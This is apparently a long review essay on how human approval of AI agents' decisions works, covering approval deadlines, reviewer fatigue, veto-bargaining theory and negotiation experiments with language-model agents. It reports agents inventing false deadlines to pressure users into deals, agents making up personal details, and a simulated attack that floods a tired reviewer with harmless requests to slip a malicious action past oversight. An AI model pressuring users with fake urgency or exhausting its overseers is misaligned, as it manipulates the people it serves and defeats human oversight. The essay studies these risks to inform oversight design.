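Counterintuitively, Friday asked most often when the cost of rescheduling a meeting was moderate, and was most autonomous when the cost was very low or very high. A mistake does little harm when the cost is low, and the agent can be confident that it should leave the meeting where it is when the cost is high. The right choice is unclear enough to justify a question only when the cost is in between. Scerri and colleagues obtained this result by changing a cost in the model and counting the states in which the computed policy was to ask, so it describes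 the model's policies, not what they observed in the office.

The same hump appeared when they varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but for a more worrying reason. When the penalty was high, Friday decided alone even though its decisions were poor, because the penalty outweighed the benefit of waiting for better ones. An agent built this way may consult its approver least in the most urgent negotiations.

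### Who sets the deadline and the default

The manager has the same formal authority in every row of the table above, but she makes 22% of the decisions with a 30-minute limit and 86% with a four-hour limit. Whoever sets the limit therefore holds part of the final decision. This may be her firm or a software vendor whose default setting nobody has changed. The supplier on the other side of the deal can also set a limit by having its agent make an offer that expires. If the offer expires in an hour, the manager has a 39% chance of answering in time, and otherwise her agent decides.

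Even a time limit that maximises expected utility depends on someone's estimates. In the example, the best waiting time is the human's response rate multiplied by the difference in value between her decision and what happens without it. If the agent's decisions are actually worth 2, not 6, the agent should wait four hours instead of two. A developer who overestimates the value of the agent's decisions will therefore set the wait too short and unintentionally take decisions away from users.

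Slow approvers decide fewer cases because they are less likely to reply within any given time limit and because the best limit for them is shorter. If the manager took four hours on average to answer, the best limit would fall to one hour, and she would decide in only 22% of cases. If she took one hour on average, the limit would rise to four hours, and she would decide in 98%. Her real authority therefore depends heavily on how quickly she replies, which has little to do with how well she understands the purchase.

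The default when the manager doesn't answer matters as much as the deadline. So far, silence has meant that the agent decides. If silence instead means rejection, and the fallback is worth nothing, the best limit is five hours, since there is more to lose. The manager then decides in 92% of cases, and the expected utility is 6.33, compared with 7.47 when silence leaves the decision to the agent. A firm that trusts the estimate of 6 for its agent gives up about 1.1 in expected utility by choosing the safer default. If it doesn't trust the estimate, the safer default may well be worth that loss.

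Deployed protocols differ in how long they wait for human approval. Some keep the task open, while others let the request expire after a day. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds an agent, describes the tradeoff. Automatically refusing a request after a time limit prevents a stall but "answers for the person". Without a limit, the decision stays with her, but the work may stop. Sending one reminder also leaves the decision with her, though the work can still stop if she ignores it.

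Better design can make the choice easier. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system stores the exact request and lets the agent continue with other tasks until the answer arrives. Waiting then holds up less work, so the approver can have more time. But by the time a late approval arrives, the price or the budget may have changed. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control system that deals with this by checking the action again after the human approves it. The approval updates the system's record, and the action goes ahead only if it still satisfies the rules.

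An agent can also invent a deadline. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents negotiated for users who had to consent to any deal. One agent told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. At her rate of response, the manager would have had less than a 2% chance of objecting in time. Agents put unfounded time pressure on their users in 2.5% of runs, ranging from 0.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 12.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The users were also language models, so the study doesn't show how often people would give in.

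### Attention as a budget

Everything so far concerns one question at a time, but a manager with several agents has a queue of them, and answering one delays the rest. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that no priority score based on each task alone can always put such a queue in the best order.

Their counterexample can be restated as a purchasing problem. The manager can answer one question at a time, and each agent can search old records for its own answer. An order for machine parts is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer. Packaging is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. Office chairs are the least urgent, and their agent has no chance. If only machine parts and packaging are waiting, the manager should deal with the machine parts first. Once the chairs join the queue, she should start with the packaging, even though nothing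 about the parts or the packaging has changed. The machine-parts agent will probably find its answer in the meantime, which would leave her free to deal with the chairs.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to weigh each question against the delay it causes. They calculate the extra loss that each pair of tasks incurs by sharing one human, and call it the *pairwise price of shared attention*. Suppose two tasks lose 4 and 1 per hour of delay, neither can continue without the manager, and she is available half of the time. The less urgent task then waits two extra hours on average, so the price is 2 × 1 = 2. In 864 simulated cases, a policy based on the sum of these prices lost 18–31% less, on average, than three simple rules for asking.

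They also tried it on a procurement task in which language-model agents had to choose among four suppliers without knowing the longest acceptable delivery time. A scripted "human" supplied the answers. When searching was expensive and this human was available only a quarter of the time, the policy cost 11.2% less than one that didn't account for the queue, though results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When searching was still expensive but the human was always available, the two policies cost the same.

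How seldom an agent asks is a poor measure of its performance. An agent that still has freight costs to add up should often ask about the delivery time at once and do the sums while it waits, but one with nothing else to do should search the records first. Wang and colleagues also show that letting an agent withdraw a question can reduce total costs while increasing the number of answers the human gives, because the agent can ask early and still search.

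In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), the human reviewer is always available but gets tired. The reviewer oversees a coding agent that tries to run commands, some of them dangerous. Fixed rules score each action's risk from 0 to 100 in clear cases, a language model scores the rest, and the system escalates every action whose score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, Turan assigns a penalty to each kind of error: 1 for an unnecessary question, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked.

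With these costs, it pays to ask about any action that has more than about a 2% chance of belonging in the blocked category, since 0.02 × 50 = 1. On Turan's 125 deliberately difficult actions, the cheapest policy was indeed to escalate almost everything. But this calculation assumes that a question always costs the same and that the reviewer always catches the danger. Turan then replaces the perfect reviewer with one whose reliability on the *n*th request is:

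reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

*C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. When *C* is 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but her catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th request and 20% by the 65th, where it stays. Turan tried different thresholds to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the system escalates everything |
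|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These percentages come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Security analysts are known to tire of alerts, but Turan assumed the shape of the decline instead of measuring it. The only human judgments in the data are Turan's own labels for the 125 actions. A language model also labelled them while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The three agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Turan acknowledges these limits and presents the result as a reason to run a study with people.

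The result also depends on the order of the requests, because in Turan's model harmless requests do damage only if they come before dangerous ones. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, extra requests at the end of the list would do no harm, and she would still catch a fifth of any dangers among them. A purchasing manager whose deals can wait until the end of the afternoon could often sort requests this way, but a coding agent that needs an answer before its next command can't.

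Where requests can't be sorted, an attacker can deliberately use up the reviewer's attention. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones, facing a reviewer with a capacity of 25. In a cautious system that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions produced 44 requests, so the malicious action arrived as the 45th and got through 40% of the time. A system that escalated only 26% of routine actions blocked the attack until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. In a negotiation, the supplier's agent could try something similar by raising a series of trivial points just outside the manager's mandate and leaving the clause that matters until last.

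## What a veto is worth when agents choose the proposal

Even an approver who never tires and reads every request carefully may have little influence over a deal. If she can only accept or reject, the result depends on which terms the agents show her. Economists and political scientists have worked out how much a proposer can gain from choosing the terms, and when the need for approval helps the approver's side instead.

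### The take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums on public spending. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback set by law, such as zero or last year's figure. Romer and Rosenthal call the official the *agenda setter* and assume that the setter wants as much spending as possible, knows what the voters want and makes a single proposal.

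In the purchasing example, suppose the supplier's agent sets the agenda and the manager's own agent only passes the proposal on to her. The supplier wants to sell 150 units a month, the most its plant can spare. The manager still wants 100 and accepts anything from 60, her fallback, to 140. The supplier's agent proposes 140 (or 139, to be safe), the manager approves it, and her firm is no better off than at 60.

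As long as the fallback is below her ideal, the largest order she will accept is as far above 100 as the fallback is below it:

largest acceptable order = 2 × 100 − fallback

With a fallback of 20, she would accept up to 180, so the supplier gets its full 150. Her firm's surplus is $300, because 150 units cost it $500 a month and 20 units would have cost it $800. With a fallback of 60, the firm's surplus was zero, but its cost was only $400. So the surplus can be larger just because her fallback is worse.

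The table compares her cost with the $500 she would bear if the supplier could ship 150 units without asking. The difference is what the veto saves her.

| Fallback | Largest order she accepts | Supplier's proposal | Her monthly cost | Saved by the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 120 | $200 | $300 |
| 60 | 140 | 140 | $400 | $100 |
| 50 | 150 | 150 | $500 | $0 |
| 20 | 180 | 150 | $500 | $0 |

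The veto is worth most to a manager who could do well without a deal, and nothing to one who badly needs a deal. In the original example, the manager's veto alone would have held the supplier to 140, but the agents settled on 120. Her agent therefore saved her another $200 a month by bargaining, twice as much as the veto did.

A right to amend would still get her 100 units, whether the fallback is 60 or 20, as long as the supplier can't reject her figure and propose another. If it can, the two sides are bargaining again, and the result depends on which side can wait longer.

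Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect of the fallback with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a replacement even though every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. They also show that voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them. In the purchasing example, a manager who agreed to a standing order of 80 units could no longer refuse those units, but the supplier could then get only 120 approved instead of 140.

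Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test using school budgets in Oregon, where a district could spend up to a certain amount without a vote. That amount was based on the district's 1916 spending, raised by 6% a year. If setters exploit bad fallbacks, districts that spent little in 1916 should have larger budgets today, other things being equal. The 1916 figure should make no difference if competition between proposals gives voters what they want. Romer and Rosenthal were still working on this test when they published the theory.

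The setter model makes a sharp prediction because it relies on strong assumptions. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. One restriction is that the setter makes only one proposal. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, let the setter propose repeatedly, with each approved policy becoming the fallback for the next vote. In their model, when the range of possible policies is rich enough, the setter always gets its favorite outcome, whatever the initial fallback was. A single approver is better protected than a legislature because every change needs her consent, so she can refuse any that would leave her worse off than at the start.

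### A proposer who has to guess

The supplier's agent could demand exactly 140 because it knew the manager's limit. Suppose instead that it thinks her ideal order is equally likely to be 90 or 100, so her limit is equally likely to be 120 or 140. Proposing 140 earns the supplier $400 half the time, or $200 on average, while proposing 120 earns a certain $300. The agent should propose 120 unless it is at least 75% sure she would accept 140. If her ideal is 100, keeping her limit private is therefore worth $200 a month to her.

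*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) proves a much more general result for a proposer who is unsure of the approver's ideal and can choose any way of bargaining, including offering a menu of options. If the approver's ideal is more likely to be close to the fallback than to the proposer's ideal, the proposer often does best by letting the approver choose anything between the fallback and the proposer's ideal. The manager could then choose any order from 60 to 150, and she would choose 100. Menus can therefore benefit the proposer as well as being a remedy for weak approvers.

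Kartik and colleagues also find that the proposer offers less choice to an approver who is more likely to share its preferences, because the proposer has less reason to fear a veto. This is a problem for an agreeable approver if the other side can see her past decisions. A supplier that has watched her approve 130 units knows that her limit is at least 130. Her own agent can also reveal her limit, for instance by telling the supplier's agent that she "could live with 140".

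### How often the agent decides

In the setter model, the manager understands the proposal perfectly and still does badly. Often she also knows less than her agent. Aghion and Tirole turn their distinction between formal and real authority into a model with two probabilities. The principal finds out what the possible projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent finds out with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favorite. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its favorite and she accepts. The agent therefore has real authority with probability:

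(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9. The manager always has the formal right to decide, but she decides only 10% of the time. Her agent decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough, so nothing happens.

Whether this is bad for her depends on how far their preferences agree. The payoffs to the principal and the agent are:

*U*ₚ = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − cost of her effort

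*U*ₐ = *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − cost of the agent's effort

*B* is the principal's gain from her favorite project, and α is the fraction of *B* she can expect if the agent chooses. *b* is the agent's benefit from its favorite project, and β is the fraction of *b* it can expect if the principal chooses. For the manager, *B* is the $400 she gains from an order of 100. If her agent's favorite is an order of 120, which gains her $200, then α is 0.5. Her expected gain is 0.1 × 400 + 0.81 × 200 = $202, before the cost of her time. If α were 1, her expected gain would be $364, and she would have little reason to mind that the agent usually decides.

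These figures assume that an informed manager can replace 120 with 100. If she has only a veto, learning more doesn't help her here, since she should approve 120 anyway. The 81% therefore understates how much control the agent has over an approver who can't amend. With only a veto, information helps her only to catch proposals worse than the fallback, such as the order for 170.

An uninformed approver can still use her authority to demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which some of the plausible projects would harm the principal and the agent can prove which ones. The principal approves a proposal only if the agent has shown her that it is harmless. In purchasing, the manager could refuse any order without a stock report and a storage quote. This works only if she can check the documents, since an agent can also write a persuasive report about an order that is too large.

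Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving subordinates authority is that it encourages them to work. A subordinate whose boss often overrules him has less reason to investigate. Suppose his effort falls so that *e* = 1 − *E*. If the manager doubles *E* from 0.1 to 0.2, *e* drops from 0.9 to 0.8, and her expected gain rises only from $202 to $208. If *e* had stayed at 0.9, her expected gain would have risen to $224. This argument applies much less to an AI agent. It can search the stock records just as thoroughly whether or not the manager will check the result, so she can look more closely at its proposals without discouraging it.

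### The human who stops paying attention

It is the human's effort that may fall instead. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm that has both an AI and a human employee. *E* is now the chance that the AI finds the firm's best option, and *e* is the chance that the employee finds out what the options are worth. Whoever has authority follows the other's recommendation when it has no information of its own. The firm's payoffs are:

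| Who has final authority | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Human | *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* |
| AI | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* |

The employee puts in less effort when the AI has authority, because the AI often makes the employee's work irrelevant. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel". Effort also falls as the AI improves, even if the employee has the final decision.

Suppose the best purchase is worth $400 to the firm, the employee's choice gives the firm 90% of that, and the AI's choice gives the employee half of what the employee's own choice would. Under one of the effort functions that Athey and colleagues use, the employee always becomes informed when there is no AI, so the firm gains $360. If the firm installs an AI that finds the best purchase half of the time and leaves the final decision to the employee, the probability that the employee becomes informed,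 *e*, falls to 0.75 and the firm gains $320. If the AI has the final decision, *e* falls to 0.5 and the firm gains $290. An AI with the final decision would have to find the best purchase about 89% of the time before the firm did better than it would without an AI.

Athey and colleagues therefore conclude that a firm may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or one whose mistakes the employee particularly dislikes, to keep the employee alert. That seems a drastic remedy for inattention, and it is unnecessary if the employee's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, because a better AI then always helps. Theory can't determine how strongly effort responds, and there is little evidence on how to divide authority at work. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on technology and workplace design and found that only 14 dealt with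 who has authority to decide.

The model still offers a useful argument when the approver is an employee: she has more reason to investigate if her decision is final than if the system treats it as one input among several. But the argument assumes that the AI pursues the firm's interests, so her inattention harms the firm only in cases the AI can't solve. If the AI's aims differ from the firm's, her inattention also lets through proposals that are bad for the firm.

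### When a principal does better without a veto

Keeping a veto can hurt an approver, even one who doesn't have to use it, because an agent who expects a veto changes what it proposes. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that when the agent knows more than the principal, a principal who keeps a veto typically does worse than one who gives the agent full control, unless the interests of the two conflict severely.

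Suppose the right order for the manager's factory is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 160 units, and only her agent can work out the exact number. The supplier will accept any order of 60 or more. The agent always aims for 20 units too many, perhaps because its developer gave too much weight to avoiding shortages. If she lets it decide, the excess costs her $200 a month.

Now suppose she keeps a veto and knows about this bias. If the right order is 65 and the agent proposes 85, she subtracts 20, concludes that 65 is right, and rejects the proposal because the fallback of 60 is closer to 65. The agent can do better by being less precise. In one equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing their own behavior, the agent proposes 140 whenever the right order is between 80 and 120. She can't tell these cases apart, and on average 140 is no worse for her than 60, so she approves. Below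 80, the order stays at 60. Above 120, the agent proposes the order it prefers and she accepts it.

| Arrangement | Her average monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | $200 |
| Agent proposes, manager can veto, fallback is 60 | $260 |
| Manager orders 110 without asking the agent | $250 |
| Agent decides alone up to a limit of 140 | $160 |

The veto leaves her worse off than if she had no say, and slightly worse off than if she had ignored the agent and ordered the middle figure. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates Dessein's condition for this kind of case. Giving the agent full control is better than keeping a veto if the agent's bias is at most a third of the distance from the fallback to the top of the range. Here that is 100 ÷ 3, or about 33 units. With a larger bias, the veto is better as long as the principal isn't too averse to risk.

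The last row shows a mandate with a limit and no approval. It works well because the limit blocks the agent's largest orders without giving it a reason to hide what it knows about the smaller ones. Mylovanov proves that a veto can do equally well if the principal can choose the fallback and the agent's bias always points in the same direction. In this example, the manager should set the fallback at 140. She would then approve every smaller proposal, since it is closer to the right order than 140 is, and the agent could never get more than 140. In practice, the existing contract usually determines the fallback, so writing the limit into the mandate would be easier.

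Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, disagrees with Dessein's conclusion. In Marino's model, some of the agent's projects are low-quality, and the agent would carry them out if nobody could stop it. If there are enough of these projects and the threat of a veto makes the agent drop them, a veto is better than full delegation, however closely the two sides' interests align. The veto can then be valuable even if the approver never uses it.

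Who is right largely depends on what kind of mistakes the agent makes. If its orders are always somewhat too large, the manager should set a limit instead of approving each order. If most orders are fine but a few are terrible, she should keep the veto, as long as she blocks the terrible ones or the prospect of her checking prevents them. A purchasing agent built on a language model could plausibly make both kinds of mistakes.

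Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who lets the agent act and can intervene afterwards, at a cost. If recalling an order and replacing it with one for 100 units costs the manager $250, she leaves an order for 120 alone, because correcting it would save only $200. She recalls an order for 170, which would cost her $700 a month. Being able to recall orders protects her against large errors if she notices them in time, but leaves the agent free to make small ones.

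### Approval at home as a bargaining advantage

The need for approval can improve a proposal as well as limit the damage from a bad one. If a negotiator can't concede, the other side may do so instead. Schelling argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later part of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000. If the seller knows this, the buyer can't convincingly claim that $16,000 is the limit. But suppose the buyer represents a company whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows that too, the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale. The buyer gets the house for $16,000 because nobody at the negotiation has the authority to pay more.

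The manager can use her mandate in the same way. Suppose she forbids her agent to order more than 110 units, makes sure that the supplier's agent can verify this limit, and then can't be reached to approve a larger order. The supplier should accept an order for 110 units, because its only alternative is the fallback, which earns it $250 less. Her firm's cost is then $100 a month, compared with $400 when the supplier could propose 140 units and she was available to approve them.

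This works only if she is absent. If the supplier's agent can ask hers to escalate, she will approve 140 after all, and the supplier has no reason to stop at 110. Schelling makes the same point about a buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. An approver who is easy to reach makes the agent safer but its limits less convincing.

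The tactic fails if both sides use it. If the supplier has forbidden its agent to accept fewer than 120 units and the manager forbids hers to accept more than 110, the agents can't agree on an order, although anything between 60 and 140 would benefit both firms. The order stays at 60, and together the firms lose the $500 a month that 120 units would have brought them. Suppose the manager expects an order of 120, worth a surplus of $200 to her, if she doesn't bind her agent. Binding it to 110 brings her $300 if the supplier is free to accept and nothing if it isn't. She should therefore bind her agent only if the chance that the supplier is already bound is less than a third.

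In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls seeing his ideas about such tactics confirmed continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. He also lists cases in which negotiators create the constraint themselves. For example, union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less than about $2. They then truthfully tell management that the members would reject $1.60. If management can't pay $2, the union can no longer prevent a strike.

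*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiations as a *two-level game*, in which a government bargains abroad and with its own supporters at home. Putnam cites a remark attributed to the former US labor secretary John Dunlop that a negotiation between two sides usually takes three agreements, one across the table and one on each side of it. Each side's *win-set* is the set of deals that could win approval at home, and two sides can agree only if their win-sets overlap. British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements before the Falklands War, but domestic opposition prevented ratification.

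Putnam's main case shows that a negotiator can also use the other side to pressure his own approvers. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to extra government spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted the German measures but privately favored them, and according to Putnam he "let himself be pushed". American negotiators occasionally asked foreign governments to press the United States harder on oil imports. In each country, foreign demands helped a faction win a domestic argument it would probably have lost, and the governments kept almost all of their promises.

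A negotiator who carries messages between the two levels can therefore influence both. The manager's agent tells her what the supplier insists on and tells the supplier what she will accept. If it presents her soft preference as a fixed limit, it may win her a better order or lose an order she would have approved.

### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

These models assume that the proposer and the approver have different goals. This is obviously true of the supplier's agent and the manager. The manager's own agent can also have different goals from hers, even though it has no career or bonus, because it pursues whatever objective its developer and her instructions gave it. Athey and colleagues point out that a firm has to define its objectives and put them into digital form before an AI can pursue them, which is difficult. An agent that counts every completed deal as a success will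 prefer 140 units to no deal, even though the manager is indifferent between the two.

A perfectly obedient agent with no aims of its own can cause the same loss. If the manager tells her agent to find an order that she would approve, 100 and 140 satisfy the instruction equally well. The agent has no reason to resist when the supplier's agent pushes the number up, so it brings her 140, and the supplier has in effect chosen the proposal. She can largely avoid this by telling her agent how much each unit above or below 100 costs her, although a careless agent may then reveal her limit.

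Competition is a stronger reason to doubt the setter model. The setter can propose 140 only because nobody else can propose 130. If a second supplier with the same costs enters, the two will undercut each other's proposals until one offers the manager her 100 units, which still earns that supplier $200. Romer and Rosenthal left open how much of the setter's power would survive real competition for the right to propose. A firm can easily invite more bids when agents handle the negotiations, so competition may well help buyers of ordinary goods. The manager in the example has only one supplier, though. Running several copies of her own agent may get her better arguments or tactics, but it doesn't give her another supplier.

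She can also replace an agent that keeps bringing her poor deals. The threat of dismissal might make an employee work harder, but it affects software only if the developer built it to respond. It may matter a great deal to the vendor. But she can't sensibly replace the agent unless she knows that better deals were available. If every proposal she sees is slightly better than the fallback, she has many acceptable orders but no evidence that another agent would have got her 100 units.

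Finally, the setter model assumes that she can't commit herself to rejecting poor offers. She could announce that she will refuse anything above 110, but refusing 130 would cost her $100 that month, so the announcement isn't very believable. It can become believable in a continuing relationship. If refusing 130 once leads the supplier to offer 110 from then on, her firm saves $200 every month afterwards and recovers the $100 in the first month. This works only if the supplier's agent, or someone who configures it, remembers the refusal and learns from it, because an agent that starts every negotiation afresh will propose 130 again.

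Software may be better than people at this kind of commitment. A program that rejects every order above 110 will still reject them when the month is nearly over and the shelves are empty. A signed limit, like the ones AP2 lets a merchant check, could prove the commitment to the other side. If the manager signs her true limit of 140, she tells the supplier how much to ask for. If she signs 110, the supplier may believe her agent can't go higher, but the supplier will still ask for 140 if it knows she can sign a new limit that afternoon.

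## Experiments on negotiations with and without a human in the decision

The theory of the veto assumes that people know what every deal is worth to them and that proposers bargain as well as possible. Recent experiments with language-model agents test what happens without those assumptions. In one, nobody could intervene once bargaining started. In another, players chose each turn whether to act themselves or use an AI. In a third, agents consulted simulated users, who had to consent before a deal was final.

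### A market without approvers

For a week in December 2025, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without asking the employees for approval or advice. Afterwards the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. The employees had made all their decisions in the interview, much as the purchasing manager decides about orders between 90 and 110 units when she writes her mandate.

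The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers who traded with colleagues and spent their employer's money, so strangers bargaining over their own savings might be less satisfied.

One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he would presumably have refused if asked. Another agent, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its user's dog, chatted about moving into a new place. Anthropic describes such details as made up, and an approver who saw only the agreed terms would have missed them.

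Anthropic also tested whether the choice of model mattered. It ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the deals from only one run. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost people roughly 12 to 13% per trade. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In the most striking case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

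Participants hardly noticed the difference between the models, giving Haiku's deals an average fairness rating of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one of the mixed runs and Opus in the other, and they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. However, they were ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, and someone who wanted a particular lamp may reasonably care more about getting it than about saving $2.

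An approval step would therefore probably have stopped the snowboard deal but not the low-priced bike sale. The seller would have seen a reasonable-sounding offer of $38 for a broken bike and could not have told from it that another agent could get $65.

Telling the agent to bargain hard didn't help much. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for that, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid no less than others. This is weak evidence about the effect of any particular instruction, because people chose their own instructions and those with more valuable belongings would ask for more. But it suggests that the prices in a mandate may matter more than its tone.

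Anthropic says that leaving humans out in this way does not reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed. The experiment had no version in which people had to approve deals, so it can't show how many of the 186 they would have refused.

### Advisors, coaches and delegates

Zhu and colleagues varied how much control people had. Each group of three people played three bargaining games, one with each form of assistance, in random order. The results cover the 243 people, out of 324 recruited, whose whole group finished all three games. The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

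Each player starts with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. A chip of any other color is worth between $0.10 and $1.00, an amount that is private and differs by player. On each of nine turns, one player offers chips of one color for chips of another, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random. Players earn the increase in the value of their chips.

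Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If the first player trades the blue chip for a green one, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. The trade creates $0.70 in total, and the number of green chips given for the blue one only determines how the players split it. The best possible set of trades for a group can be calculated, so Zhu and colleagues could express each group's total gain as a share of the maximum.

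On every turn, players could act alone or use that game's Advisor, Coach or Delegate. Players could change the Advisor's suggestions before sending them, but they couldn't veto or change what the Delegate did. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other players couldn't tell when someone was using one of them.

| | Players who would choose it for another game | Share of offers made with its help | Change in the group's gain, as a share of the maximum |
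|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 55% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. People who preferred the Advisor often mentioned control, and one liked that "I still have full control". Yet only access to the Delegate came with a noticeable gain for the group. Groups without AI had reached 0.537 of the maximum in an earlier experiment, so a gain of 0.084 would bring them to about 0.62.

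That gain has a *p*-value of 0.033, which rises to 0.10 after Zhu and colleagues correct for testing three forms of assistance. The corrected value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence for the gain is suggestive at best.

The comparison with the earlier experiment is also less exact than it appears. Zhu and colleagues write that both experiments paid people at the same rates, with a base of $10, but Qian and colleagues report a base payment of $4. Qian and colleagues also divided their 216 participants evenly among games with two, three and four colors, whereas the instructions for the newer study's AI list four. These differences affect all three forms of assistance alike, so they matter less for the contrast between the Delegate and the Advisor, but the published tests compare each form with the older games, not with the other forms.

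### Did human judgment lower the group's gain?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter". People ignored, edited or overrode the AI's suggestions and drifted back toward the smaller, more even swaps they make without help. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer sent it unchanged 71% of the time. When they edited it, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Players with the Coach changed their offer after only 31% of its comments and kept their first answer to another player's offer 96% of the time.

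Adding up the gains from the trades that went through can show whether this filter explains the result. The table covers 81 games of each kind and leaves out a few trades in which the AI failed to respond.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades offered with AI help | 158, averaging $3.20 | 157, averaging $2.90 | 160, averaging $3.29 |
| Trades offered by hand | 157, averaging $2.68 | 200, averaging $2.75 | 186, averaging $3.11 |
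| Total gain | $926 | $1,005 | $1,105 |

The AI-assisted trades in Advisor games were almost as numerous and almost as good as those in Delegate games, which suggests that people did not spoil the Advisor's suggestions by editing them. Delegate games created $179 more than Advisor games, but $158 of that came from trades that players had offered by hand. Players did not bypass the Advisor more often, since they used it for more of their offers than they did the Delegate.

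Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bold offers improved the whole market, including trades between people who weren't using it. But they note that the Advisor games had just as many successful AI-assisted offers and no such improvement. They therefore add that skilled bargainers may have preferred to play by hand when the alternative was to hand over the turn completely. That preference could move good trades from the first row of the table to the second, but it can't by itself explain a higher total.

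Time pressure is a rival explanation. Each turn lasted 60 seconds, and the AI took 10.55 seconds on average to reply. Players with the Advisor had to wait for its suggestion, read it and decide in the time left. Players with the Coach also had to write a draft first, while the Delegate sent its offer directly. Zhu and colleagues accept that the delay may have discouraged people from using the Advisor and the Coach, and propose stopping the clock while the model works.

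The delay probably hurt the Coach, which people used least. It explains the Advisor's result less well, because players used the Advisor more than the Delegate despite the wait, and anyone who made an offer by hand without asking for help had the full minute. Neither explanation accounts for most of the difference between Advisor and Delegate games, and with a corrected *p*-value of 0.10, some of that difference may be due to chance. A purchasing manager who has all afternoon to consider an order for 120 units is also under much less time pressure than a player with 49 seconds left.

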